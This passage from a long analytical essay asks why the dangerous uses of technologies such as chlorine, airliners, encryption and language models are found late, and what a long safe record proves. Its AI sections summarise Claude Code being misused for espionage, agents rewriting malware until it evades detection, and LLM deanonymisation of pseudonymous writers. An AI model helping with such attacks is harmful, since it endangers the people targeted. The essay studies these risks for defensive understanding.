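Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and the 80–90% estimate is its own. As with its software findings, the company benefits if Claude looks powerful, though admitting that spies used it could also hurt the company's reputation.

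The espionage report does not name the version of Claude involved, so nobody outside the company can calculate exactly how long that model had been public. But in its announcement of the case, Anthropic wrote that the attack relied on features that had not existed, or had been much less developed, a year earlier: the models' general intelligence, their ability to work through a long series of actions on their own, and their access to software tools. If this is right, the attackers could not have done the same thing with a model from 2023, and they used a new ability soon after it appeared.

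The method then spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted it, from state services to individuals. Anyone can now download free programs that do much of what the Chinese group's own software did. One Russian-speaking spy had AI agents test his malware against security products and rewrite it until the products could not detect it. Criminals connected with the ShinyHunters extortion group scanned 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code.

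Anthropic selected these cases as notable, so they do not show how common the method is. The cyberattacks all involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos models, which shows that attackers can do a lot of damage without the best model. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the absence of Fable and Mythos from the attacks, but access to Mythos Preview was restricted, so most attackers had little opportunity to try it.

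### Identifying anonymous writers

Many people write online under false names and assume that nobody will bother to work out who they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) showed that language models can do this cheaply and on a large scale. The researchers gave an AI agent internet access and the profiles and posts of users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The agent identified people with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

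They also designed a method for matching people across two collections of pseudonymous writing. A model first extracts clues to identity from each person's text. A search then finds the most similar people in the other collection, and a model reasons about the best candidates to eliminate false matches. Earlier research, such as a study of Netflix film ratings, needed structured data, but this method works on ordinary posts from any site.

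A determined investigator could always have identified some of these writers, but the effort required helped protect them. Language models reduce that effort, even for old posts. Somebody who posted carefully in 2012 may have judged the risk correctly at the time, but the posts became dangerous once a machine could read the whole archive, and the writer can't remove copies that other people have saved.

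### Telling an old ability from a new one

Researchers can test whether an ability is new or was previously undiscovered by trying the new method on an old model. Chain-of-thought prompting worked on the original GPT-3, so the model's ability to reason step by step had gone unnoticed since 2020. If a method fails on every earlier model, the ability is new.

| Finding | Starting point | First known date | Old or new ability |
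|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GPT-3, 2020 | 2021 suggested, 2022 measured | Old |
| Prompt injection | GPT-3, 2020 | May 2022 | Old |
| Emergent misalignment | GPT-4o, 2024 | 2025 | Old for GPT-4o, unknown for earlier models |
| Extortion and espionage with Claude Code | Features absent or immature in late 2024 | June and September 2025 | Mostly new |
| Identifying anonymous writers | Uncertain | February 2026 | Uncertain |

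People seldom run this test, because a new attack usually draws attention to the newest model. The same uncertainty applies to the old software flaws that Mythos found. The answer affects what a developer can learn from a case, because the developer's tests missed the ability if it was old, but the earlier tests may have been accurate if it was new.

Many cases depend on both a model's abilities and someone's idea for using them. The attackers of September 2025 needed a capable model, but somebody also had to think of the program that divided up the work. A slightly older model with a better program might have managed a cruder version of the same attack.

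### Months or decades

The latencies in the table are all about two years or less, compared with more than a century for chlorine and decades for airliners. This difference may mean that people now find dangerous uses much faster. There is good reason to expect this, since a new model reaches very many users almost at once, and trying an idea takes them only a few minutes.

GPT-3 is only about six years old, so the evidence can't yet show whether some dangerous uses of such models take twenty years to find. Suppose GPT-3 had a hundred dangerous uses and people found two a year for fifty years. By now they would know of about twelve, found an average of three years after its release. Anyone who studied those twelve would think that discovery was quick, although the average for all hundred would be 25 years.

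The older cases have the opposite bias, because they were chosen for their late discovery. A fair comparison would need a complete list of dangerous uses for both kinds of technology, including those found immediately.

A use that nobody finds in a model's first few years may stay unknown. Researchers tend to lose interest in an old model when a better one appears, and a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. Open-weight models, however, remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

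The speed of copying is easier to establish. According to Anthropic, the method of the 2025 espionage campaign spread to very different kinds of attackers within eleven months. By contrast, about fifty years passed between the first known vehicle ramming and the surge after 2014. Fast copying is not unique to AI, since the British released chlorine five months after the Germans used it at Ypres.

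## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the seven cases, someone thought of the dangerous use, or something close to it, years before anyone carried it out. The table below compares the cases. Where no real attack is known, "first act" means the first working test.

| Case | Available since | First known idea | First act | Discoverer | Missing complement | Earlier warnings | Speed of spread | Time to a fix |
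|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1774; liquid in bulk, late 1880s | 1862 | 1915 | An army and its scientists | Bulk liquid chlorine | Hague Declaration, 1899 | Britain copied it in five months | Days to weeks for masks; no full fix |
| Airliners as weapons | 1958 (large US jets) | 1974 | 2001 | Terrorists | A pilot willing to die | Several, 1994–1999 | Not copied by 2010 | About 70 minutes until passengers resisted; locked doors later |
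| Poisoned capsules | 1960 (Tylenol) | Unknown | 1982 | Unknown killer | None | A Halloween poisoning, 1974 | Apparent copycat within a week | 37 days for a rule, 16 months for all shops |
| Encryption for extortion | 1970s (public-key) | 1996 | 2006, by one account | Researchers, then criminals | Irreversible payment | The 1996 paper | Slow until 2013, then fast | Backups help; no full fix |
| Old flaws in chips and software | About 1995 (chips), 1999 (oldest software flaw) | Early 1990s (chips) | 2017 and 2026, in tests | Defenders | Reliable cache timing (chips) | A paper from the early 1990s | Several teams within a year | Months for Meltdown, years for Spectre; many software flaws still open |
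| Drug-discovery models | Uncertain | Uncertain | 2021, on a computer only | The makers | Making and delivering the chemicals | An invitation to discuss misuse, 2020 | No known attack | None for the models |
| Language models | 2020 (GPT-3) | 2022 (prompt injection) | 2025 (serious attacks) | Users, researchers, criminals, spies | Products that let a model act | A private report, May 2022 | All kinds of attacker within 11 months | None for prompt injection |

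The gap between the first known idea of the dangerous use and the first act was 53 years for chlorine, 27 for airliners and 10 for encryption. The gaps get shorter, but three cases picked for their lateness can't establish a trend towards faster use.

The warnings in the table also vary in how clear they were. The governments that signed the Hague Declaration had specifically renounced gas shells, while the 1974 poisoning looks like a warning only to someone who already knows about the Tylenol poisonings.

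Fixes came quickly when few people had to act and the technology could stay as it was, as with sealed medicine bottles. Encryption, toxicity prediction and a language model's tendency to follow written instructions are harder to fix, because the dangerous use relies on the same property as the ordinary use.

### Five conditions

Five conditions might explain why a discovery came when it did. Several of these judgements are debatable.

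| Case | Deadlock or failure | Missing complement arrives | Two known practices combined | Protection by custom | More searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Airliners as weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poisoned capsules | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encryption for extortion | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Old flaws in chips and software | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
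| Drug-discovery models | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Language models | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Deadlock or failure explains the use of chlorine well, since the German army could not break through the trenches and was short of ammunition. It also explains the earlier hijackings. According to the 2010 workshop report by Rasmussen and Hafez, the PFLP turned to airliners after Israel had defeated the Arab armies in 1967 and made cross-border raids harder. The explanation is weaker for September 11, although Ramzi Yousef had tried and failed to bring down the same towers in 1993. It does not explain the other cases. Criminals were making good money from fake antivirus software in 2008, the researchers who found Spectre and Meltdown were not responding to deadlock or failure, and the Tylenol killer's motive is unknown.

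A missing complement explains the delay best for encryption. It also explains it fairly well for the processor flaws, which researchers could not exploit until they had learned to read a cache through timing. For chlorine, it explains when a large attack became possible but not why another 27 years passed before one happened. Al-Qaeda produced its own complement by sending recruits to flight schools that had been open all along. A missing complement does not explain the delay for Tylenol, where nothing was missing, or for the drug-discovery model, whose scoring Urbina and Ekins could reverse with what they already had. The skill and equipment needed to turn a list of molecules into a weapon are still a serious obstacle.

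The most widely shared condition is a combination of two known practices. Hijacking and suicide bombing were both familiar before they were combined in 2001, as were computer viruses and public-key encryption before 1996. The Tylenol killer combined poisoning with the old practice of opening packages in shops. The drug-discovery model is the clear exception, because its makers only reversed one part of a program. Finding most of the 2026 software flaws also depended more on patient reading of old code than on a new combination. But the condition fits so many cases partly because it is so broad. Almost any invention, harmless or not, combines two earlier things, so the condition would be of little use for identifying dangerous technologies in advance.

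Custom protects people when others could easily harm them but, out of habit or decency, do not. Medicine on open shelves is the clearest example. Airline crews similarly relied on hijackers wanting to live, as they usually had, and until 1915 some protection against gas came from officers who thought it dishonourable. Custom did not protect against the processor flaws. Engineers believed an attack was impossible, and their mistaken belief could not stop anyone who tested it. Nor does custom explain why encryption was not used for extortion sooner, since extortionists were willing but had no safe way to collect the money. Custom partly explains why people who wrote under false names stayed anonymous, but the effort needed to identify them also protected them.

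Increased searching explains the software cases but very little else. Many specialists were studying processors by 2017, and huge numbers of users have experimented with language models. In the chlorine case, however, most of the research came after Ypres. There is no sign of a wider search for ways to poison shoppers before 1982, and Young and Yung were only two people.

None of the five conditions explains the drug-discovery experiment well. The researchers had no new tool or pressing need, but conference organizers had asked them how somebody could misuse their work. Being asked might therefore be a sixth condition. It would need to be tested on other cases, since a condition suggested by one case will easily fit that case.

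### Terrorist groups that innovated

Rasmussen and Hafez looked for similar patterns in terrorism. In August 2010 they brought together 15 experts in Monterey, California, to discuss seven cases. Two were the PFLP hijackings and September 11, so the workshop does not provide independent evidence about airliners. The other five were the 1973 murder of the Spanish prime minister, the 1984 Brighton hotel bombing, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and the 2005 London bombings. For nearly every case, two experts separately answered the same questions.

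The experts agreed that terrorist innovation is often a gradual synthesis of earlier innovations and seldom a leap. In 1973 the Basque group ETA killed Spain's prime minister, Luis Carrero Blanco, with explosives in a tunnel under a Madrid street. The idea for the tunnel came from a 1969 prison break in which ten ETA members dug their way out. ETA had first considered kidnapping him, then shooting him, but found both impractical. The group was also lucky that he drove to church by the same route every day and that a flat beside the route was available to rent.

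The experts mostly saw innovation as a way of solving a problem, such as tighter security or a failed strategy. They also considered leaders central to it. In nearly all seven cases, a leader demanded, funded or justified the new method. Several experts described leaders who made the main decisions but left the execution to subordinates. George Habash, who led the PFLP, left a deputy, Wadi Haddad, free to plan the hijackings, which were Haddad's idea.

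Falkenhayn and Haber fit this pattern quite well. But a leader matters most when an idea needs money, staff and secrecy, and several of the late discoveries needed little of any of them. Jann Horn was working alone when he found the processor flaws, and the Tylenol killer may have had no accomplice.

The experts at the workshop were pessimistic about prediction. In five of the seven cases, they thought police or intelligence work could have produced a warning, but some of the signs made sense only afterwards. There were too many ways to combine old methods, and a sign that mattered for one attack could be useless for the next. Rasmussen and Hafez concluded that analysts may have to work case by case.

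This pessimism applies more to guessing the next method than to noticing preparations for it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the sarin attack, had already carried out at least 20 attacks with chemical or biological agents, and the police had ignored neighbours who complained of strange smells. The experts thought good police work should have uncovered the sarin plot. The 9/11 Commission's four steps also apply to one method at a time, so they are compatible with the workshop's advice, but they depend on somebody having already picked the right method to study.

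In *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*, Dolnik (2006) tested ten possible causes of innovation on four organisations, including Aum Shinrikyo. Like the participants in the workshop, which he later attended, he found that most advances were incremental, as terrorists got better at using what they already had. But he thought the best predictor of whether a group would innovate was a non-rational fascination with a particular weapon or technology, or with innovation itself. Groups without this fascination tended to react to pressure by adjusting their methods, choosing more kinds of target or attacking harder.

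If Dolnik is right, deadlock alone is a poor predictor of innovation, because most groups respond to it by doing more of what they already do. This would help explain why armies and terrorists are often stuck but rarely come up with something new. Fascination also mattered in some cases that had nothing to do with terrorism. Young and Yung began with a creature from a horror film, and the Graz researchers wrote their test programs at home on a Sunday. However, Dolnik's definition of innovation includes improvements to an existing method, so much of what he studied would not qualify as a difference in kind.

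### Functional fixedness

A simpler reason for overlooking a use is that people who know what an object is normally for find it harder to see what else it could do. The German psychologist Karl Duncker called this functional fixedness.

In *Thinking Outside of the Box*, Behrens (2003) describes Duncker's best-known experiment. Each participant had to mount three candles on a door at eye level, using objects on a table that included thumbtacks and three small cardboard boxes. The intended solution was to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them. Participants who were given the boxes filled with the candles, tacks and matches had more difficulty than those given empty boxes, because they had seen the boxes as containers and were slower to see them as shelves.

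Duncker tried five such problems, and the effect appeared in all but one. Terborg (1968), in *Dissipation of Functional Fixedness by Means of Conceptual Grouping Tasks*, notes that Duncker used few participants and reported no tests of statistical significance. But in 1952 Adamson repeated three of the problems with more people and better controls and got the same result.

The effect seems to develop in childhood. In *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, German and Defeyter (2000) asked 60 children to help a toy bear reach a high shelf, which they could do by turning a box over and building on top of it. Seven-year-olds who solved the problem took an average of 29 seconds if the box had been empty and 115 seconds if it had held other objects. Five-year-olds took about the same time in both cases. In a larger repetition, 18% of seven-year-olds used the box if they had first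 seen it as a container, compared with 89% if they had not. For five-year-olds, the figures were 64% and 65%. German and Defeyter suggest that young children accept any purpose a person has for an object as its function, so they have less to unlearn.

Behrens connects fixedness to September 11, when the hijackers treated box cutters as weapons and a fully fuelled aircraft as a bomb. The drug-discovery researchers are a better example of fixedness, because they thought of toxicity only as something to remove. Cryptographers who thought of encryption only as protection are a similar example.

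Fixedness can't explain decades of delay by itself. If each person had only the 18% chance of success of those seven-year-olds, there would still be a 98% chance that at least one of 20 people working separately would succeed. Millions of people had flown in airliners by 1974, and at least one of them did think of crashing a plane into a building. Fixedness probably matters more for small groups with the same training, such as a company's staff or a board of executives, because their members are likely to miss the same things. The participants in these experiments also knew that there was a problem to solve, whereas nobody had asked Johnson & Johnson to work out how someone could poison its customers.

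Fixedness may also matter less for difficult discoveries. In *Functional fixedness in tool use* (2018), Munoz-Rubke, Olson and colleagues gave 153 students six mechanical puzzles. Some had first learned a use for the tools that would not help, while others had learned the right use or had no training. The misleading training caused students to get stuck on simple puzzles but made no difference on the harder ones. Finding Meltdown was surely closer to a hard puzzle, and the obstacle was a lack of technique. A good intuitive grasp of physics protected students from fixedness, but a high score on a creativity test did not. This weakly suggests that people who understand how a technology works would be better at finding its misuses than people who are good at brainstorming.

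Terborg tested whether practice could help people see unusual uses for objects. He asked 100 students to complete an electrical circuit with wires that were too short, which they could do by bridging the gap with the metal blade of a screwdriver. Some of them had first practised sorting objects by unusual uses. This did not help when the uses had nothing to do with electricity. Practice with electrical uses seemed to help, but the result was not statistically significant. The evidence is thin, with only 20 students in each group, but it fits the experience of the drug-discovery researchers, who needed a question about their own kind of tool before they saw its dangerous use.

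### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has a more radical explanation, which also uses the example of a screwdriver. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear fish. Kauffman argues that nobody could ever complete this list, because the uses depend on what other objects are around and what people want, and some of those objects and wants do not exist yet. The uses also have no natural order, so knowing the first hundred does not tell anyone how to derive the next. He concludes that no step-by-step procedure can generate all of them, and that nobody can put a probability on a use without knowing the full range of possibilities. He makes the same argument about evolution, in which an organ that served one function can come to serve another.

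This fits the cases in which the dangerous use depended on a second technology that came later. In 1976, a list of the uses of public-key encryption could hardly have included locking a hospital's files and demanding a ransom in bitcoin. The same point is also a good reason to distrust any assurance that a technology has no dangerous uses.

But a defender doesn't need to list every use of a screwdriver, because most are harmless. Someone worried about mass murder can start from the harm and work backwards, asking which common objects hold a lot of energy or poison and who could get at them. An airliner would come up early. People can sometimes anticipate even a complement that doesn't exist yet, as Young and Yung did when they foresaw the importance of electronic money more than a decade before bitcoin.

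Kauffman's argument also does not predict timing. It would be just as true if armies had used chlorine in 1800 or had never used it, so the seven cases cannot confirm it. For chlorine, airliners and encryption, the delay came after people had found the dangerous use.

### Misuses that stayed rare

All seven cases ended in a discovery, so they cannot show whether the five conditions are less common among technologies that nobody has misused. Rasmussen and Hafez acknowledge that their workshop had the same weakness, because it had no failed innovations for comparison. They write that the supposed causes "could well be present in other cases that did not produce innovation".

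Some feared misuses have stayed rare even though the conditions for them looked favourable. Behrens recalls reports that the September 11 attackers had also planned to spread poison from crop-dusting aircraft. Such planes had been in ordinary use for decades, and the reports made the idea widely known, but no attack of this kind seems to have followed.

Chemical terrorism is another example. Aum Shinrikyo had about $1 billion, trained scientists and a leader obsessed with new weapons. It released sarin on five subway lines in the morning rush hour, intending to kill thousands, but killed about a dozen people. In the following decade, many writers expected chemical, biological and nuclear attacks to become easier. Dolnik replied that they had not explained why a group would spend heavily on a weapon that few people understand and that might kill its own members, when it already has weapons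 that work. Attacks with bombs and guns have remained far more common.

The Second World War does not fit the deadlock explanation well. Britain and Germany both had stocks of gas and years of experience with it, and each faced defeat at times. Yet neither used it against the other's troops or cities, probably because each expected the other to retaliate with gas.

Like the seven cases, these examples are hand-picked. They show that the conditions can be present without a dangerous use becoming common, but not how often that happens.

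A fair sample would start from a list of technologies compiled without looking at what became of them, such as every product in a certain share of American homes by 1950. Researchers would follow each one for the same number of years and count the dangerous uses found at once as well as the late ones, including failed and foiled attempts. They would record a product with no known misuse after 70 years as having gone 70 years without a discovery, not as safe. Ideally, whoever judged whether the conditions were present would not know the outcome, though this would be hard to arrange for well-known cases such as September 11.

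The comparison group could change the conclusions. Suppose 90% of late discoveries combined two known practices. If people had also combined known practices in 90% of the technologies without a dangerous use, this condition would not help predict a late discovery. If they had done so in only 30%, the condition would triple the odds of a late discovery.

Such a sample would have to be very large. If one technology in a hundred led to a late discovery, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 to find 30 cases. It would take less work to match each known case with similar technologies from the same period, comparing chlorine with other industrial gases, for instance, and Tylenol with other goods on open shelves. Researchers could use these comparisons to test the five conditions, but not to estimate how common late discoveries are.

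## What a long safe record can and cannot prove

A year without a dangerous discovery is weak evidence of safety if hardly anyone was looking for dangerous uses. If people have used a technology for 25 years and nobody has found a catastrophic use for it, a simple calculation puts the chance of a first such discovery in the next year at about 4%. It therefore seems reasonable to expect another safe year, but the calculation assumes that every past year was an equally strong test.

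### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose dangerous discoveries occur at a constant average rate of λ per year, and nobody knows what λ is. The chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−λT). Someone with no idea of the rate might start with a uniform prior, which means regarding every value of λ as equally plausible. After T years without a discovery, Bayes' rule gives each value a weight of T·e^(−λT), so low rates now look more plausible than high ones. The chance of another t years without a discovery is the average of e^(−λt) over those weights:

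∫₀^∞ T·e^(−λT) · e^(−λt) dλ = T / (T + t)

The chance of at least one discovery in the next t years is therefore t / (T + t). With T = 25 and t = 1, this is 1/26, or 3.8%.

A rougher method, the "rule of three", gives an upper bound of 3/T on the yearly rate of dangerous discoveries after T clean years, meaning years without one. If the true rate were 3/T, the chance of T clean years would be e^(−3), or about 5%, and any higher rate would make that chance even smaller. After 25 clean years the bound is 12% a year, so the record cannot rule out a rate of about one dangerous discovery every eight years. It would take 300 clean years to bring the bound down to 1% a year.

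### Counting effort instead of years

People find dangerous uses by looking for them or by accident while doing something else. Either way, the number of people working with a technology, and how hard they look, should matter more than how many years have passed. The formula still works if T is the search effort so far and t is the effort still to come. Suppose each of the past 25 years brought one unit of effort.

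| Effort next year, compared with an average past year | Chance of a first discovery |
|---|---|
| The same | 3.8% |
| 5 times as much | 17% |
| 25 times as much | 50% |
| 100 times as much | 80% |

In the third row, next year brings as much searching as the previous 25 years together, and the reassuring 4% becomes an even chance.

A long safe record is also weaker evidence when search effort grows steadily. If effort doubles every year, each new year brings slightly more searching than all earlier years combined, so the chance of discovering a dangerous use in the next year stays at about 50% however long the record gets. If effort grows by 10% a year, that chance is about 10% after 25 safe years and never falls below 9%. With constant effort, it would fall to 1% after 99 years.

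### How the assumptions change the answer

The formula assumes a uniform prior and a constant yield (each unit of effort is equally likely to produce a discovery), and either assumption could be wrong.

| Assumption | Next year brings an average year's effort | Next year brings 25 years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, constant yield | 3.8% | 50% |
| Prior that favours low rates (proportional to 1/√λ) | 1.9% | 29% |
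| Even chance beforehand that no dangerous use exists | 0.7% | 11% |
| New effort half as productive as old | 2.0% | 33% |
| New effort four times as productive as old | 14% | 80% |

The third row also depends on an assumed discovery rate if a dangerous use does exist, here an exponential prior with an average of one discovery per 25 units of effort. This row may be the fairest for a household product, since most household products probably have no catastrophic second use, but it would be far too optimistic for a program with a million lines of code, which almost certainly contains flaws. Although the figures vary a lot, doing 25 years' worth of searching in one year raises the chance of a discovery at least fivefold in every row.

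The yield from searching can fall because searchers have already covered the easy places, and it drops to zero if they only repeat old tests. It can also jump when something a new use requires becomes available. Counting from 1774, the formula would have put the chance of a first chlorine attack in 1881 at just under 1%, but it would not have reflected the bulk supply of chlorine that became available later that decade.

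### A test on software flaws

Nobody can check a figure like 4% against a single technology, because it either produces a disaster that year or doesn't. *Rare Events* (2009), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that it is "simply not possible" to validate predictive models of rare events that have not occurred. It recommended working on smaller, testable questions. Hidden software flaws are a good subject for such tests because there are so many of them.

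*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, uses records of 207 exploits, which are programs that attack through a software flaw. A private research group collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. For 127 of them, Ablon and Bogart could estimate how long the underlying flaw stayed secret after the group found it. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

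A constant rate of discovery fitted the data reasonably well. At that rate, an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5% of the remaining secret flaws become public each year.

| Share of flaws that had become public | Time at a constant rate | Time estimated from the data |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| Half | 4.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Three quarters | 9.6 years | 9.5 years |

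A constant rate fits the data well except at the start, when flaws came out faster than it predicts, presumably because some were easy to find. After that, a flaw's age seems to have made little difference. One that had stayed secret for eight years was about as likely to come out in the next year as one that had stayed secret for three, although few exploits in the sample were that old. The formula t / (T + t) would have put the chance at 25% after three years and 11% after eight, so it overstates how much a long silence lowered the risk for these flaws.

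Flaws that the group found after 2008 became public faster than those it found earlier. More searching by outsiders would explain this, but Ablon and Bogart did not measure search effort.

Their data also show that a clean public record can be misleading. About three quarters of these flaws stayed secret for more than a year and a half after the group found them, and about half for more than five years. Building a working exploit took a median of only 22 days, so the time needed to prepare an attack cannot explain the silence. Governments also have a reason to keep quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if flaws last long enough and others rarely find them, a good-faith official review would seldom vote to disclose the flaws the National Security Agency holds.

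One flaw in the collection was harmless in the 32-bit version of a system but became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out. Anyone who had tested it thoroughly in the 32-bit version would have been right to call it safe, but that result would not have held for the 64-bit version.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Within a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. This is less than half the 13.5% above, probably because the survival estimate left out flaws whose status was uncertain or that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. Over the full 14 years, outsiders found and disclosed 40%.

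In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates. They looked mostly at serious flaws that people had reported to software makers, and counted how many more than one person had found independently. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android (77 of 352) and 12.7% overall. An earlier version of the study gave a higher figure for Chrome because it included duplicates that Google's testing system had filed automatically.

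The two studies measured different things. The private group looked for flaws it could keep, often using different methods from people who report flaws publicly. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only when it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any case in which two parties found the same flaw, even if one was the software's maker. Herr and colleagues' figures are probably still too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. In 2014, for example, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

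A low rate of rediscovery can mean that many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws, with 10 in common. The second team found 10% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 10% of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 1,000. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Ablon and Bogart note that a small overlap could instead mean that flaws are very hard to find. In either case, a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that the program had no flaws.

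### Whether old code becomes safer

Finding and fixing flaws should make a program safer as it ages, unless new code adds flaws as fast as programmers remove old ones. Herr and colleagues cite a simulation by the bug-bounty company HackerOne and researchers at Harvard and MIT, in which the rediscovery rate was 9% for immature software and under 1% for mature software. No formal paper describes the simulation's method or data. Even if the result is right, it could mean that mature software has few flaws left or that the remaining ones are hard to find. In 2026 a language model found flaws up to 27 years old, which suggests that at least some of the remaining flaws are hard to find.

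Software does not become safer with age if nobody maintains it. Thirteen of the 207 exploits worked on products whose makers had stopped issuing updates, so those flaws will remain for as long as anyone uses the products. Another 21 stopped working on current versions because programmers had revised the code, apparently without knowing that it contained a security flaw.

The figures for lifetimes and rediscovery all predate the use of advanced language models to search for flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that major organisations published in May 2026 and found about 3.6 times the 2025 level. If the discovery of secret flaws sped up by the same factor, their average life would fall from 6.9 years to under two. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how quickly an estimated lifetime could become out of date.

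### Easy nukes

A single software flaw usually does limited damage, and people can learn from it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers inventions that might do too much damage for anyone to learn in time. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilárd had instead found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

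In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilárd would want other physicists to stay away from the subject, but he couldn't persuade them without explaining why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, students would wonder why and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would find the method independently. Governments could seize batteries and ban glassmaking, but broken glass would still be everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people abandon many of the cities, and the authorities use constant surveillance and harsh punishments to keep them from the banned materials.

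A safe record would have given no warning. If people had been making glass for 3,000 years without a disaster, the formula would have put the chance of a first one in 1933 at about 0.03%. Intuitions about what is physically plausible would not have helped much either. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion costs about $50,000, so the energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

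Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes first. It would need much more capacity to prevent crimes before they happen, much stronger global governance, or a population in which nobody wanted to cause such destruction. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over ten years.

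Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Laplace's rule of succession supports this caution when it is applied to inventions instead of years. With a uniform prior, a million harmless inventions would make the next one very unlikely to be a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. But there would still be about an even chance of at least one black ball in the next million.

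A long safe record is even weaker evidence that an invention can't kill everyone. If it had already done so, nobody would be here to examine the record, so every civilisation that looks back finds that it has survived. This problem doesn't affect the records of chlorine and airliners, because plenty of people survived to report the attacks that used them.

### Chance and understanding

One reply to the "easy nukes" story is that if a simple arrangement of common materials could cause a catastrophe, it should have happened by accident long ago. People have made this argument about hypothetical forms of matter, such as a kind of ice that would freeze the oceans. They argue that if such ice were possible, water would have fallen into that arrangement at some point over billions of years.

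Nielsen objects that there are so many possible arrangements that only a tiny fraction have occurred by chance. People who understand water would use that understanding to decide where to search, rather than trying arrangements at random. He thinks dangerous new weapons usually come from this kind of search and seldom from accident.

A combination lock with 20 digits has 10^20 combinations. Someone trying one per second for four billion years would get through about 0.1% of them, but someone who knew how to feel each digit click into place would need at most 200 tries. Billions of years of failed guesses would make the lock look secure to a person counting attempts, but they wouldn't show how long it would hold against someone who could feel the clicks.

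Nuclear fission has started a chain reaction by chance in nature at least once, in uranium ore in Gabon, as Sandberg mentions in *Differential Technology Development*. But the ore acted as a reactor, not a bomb, and did not show that a bomb was possible.

Experience can also falsely reassure experts. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, as saying of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Everything Leahy knew about explosives came from chemical ones, so his experience was largely irrelevant to an atomic bomb.

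Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so somebody with a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants might have a safe record going back to the beginning of their history, but only because they didn't know enough chemistry to start such a fire.

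More effort brings more discoveries, and if understanding improves, each unit of effort also yields more, so the constant-yield formula gives too low a figure. Better understanding can also lower the estimate, when people learn enough to show that a feared disaster is impossible. We now know that glass, metal and a battery cannot set off a nuclear explosion, and that knowledge is much better evidence than any number of years in which nobody did it.

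### Objections to the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's argument but finds the urn too crude a model. Inventors build on existing technologies in steps that other people can follow, rather than drawing at random, so Ćirković thinks it should be possible to map future technologies, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to the owner but is routine for a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together.

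He is right about random draws, which counts against using the formula for inventions in general. A map would be most useful for technologies that need rare materials or large facilities. The idea is less convincing for new uses of old things, which Kauffman argued nobody could ever list in full. Drawing the map would also mean searching for dangerous technologies, so its makers would face Szilárd's problem of how to warn people without telling them what to build. Keeping people from developing the technologies on the map would be hard as well. Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban or restrict technologies and finds that none was completely effective. Bans worked best when a technology needed large, visible facilities or when few people wanted it.

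A stronger objection is that people who search also find defences. Bostrom allows for this when he describes a period of vulnerability that ends once an affordable protection arrives. Sandberg argues that the order of inventions therefore matters, even if people eventually make them all. For instance, if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. He favours speeding up protective technologies so that they are ready before the dangers appear.

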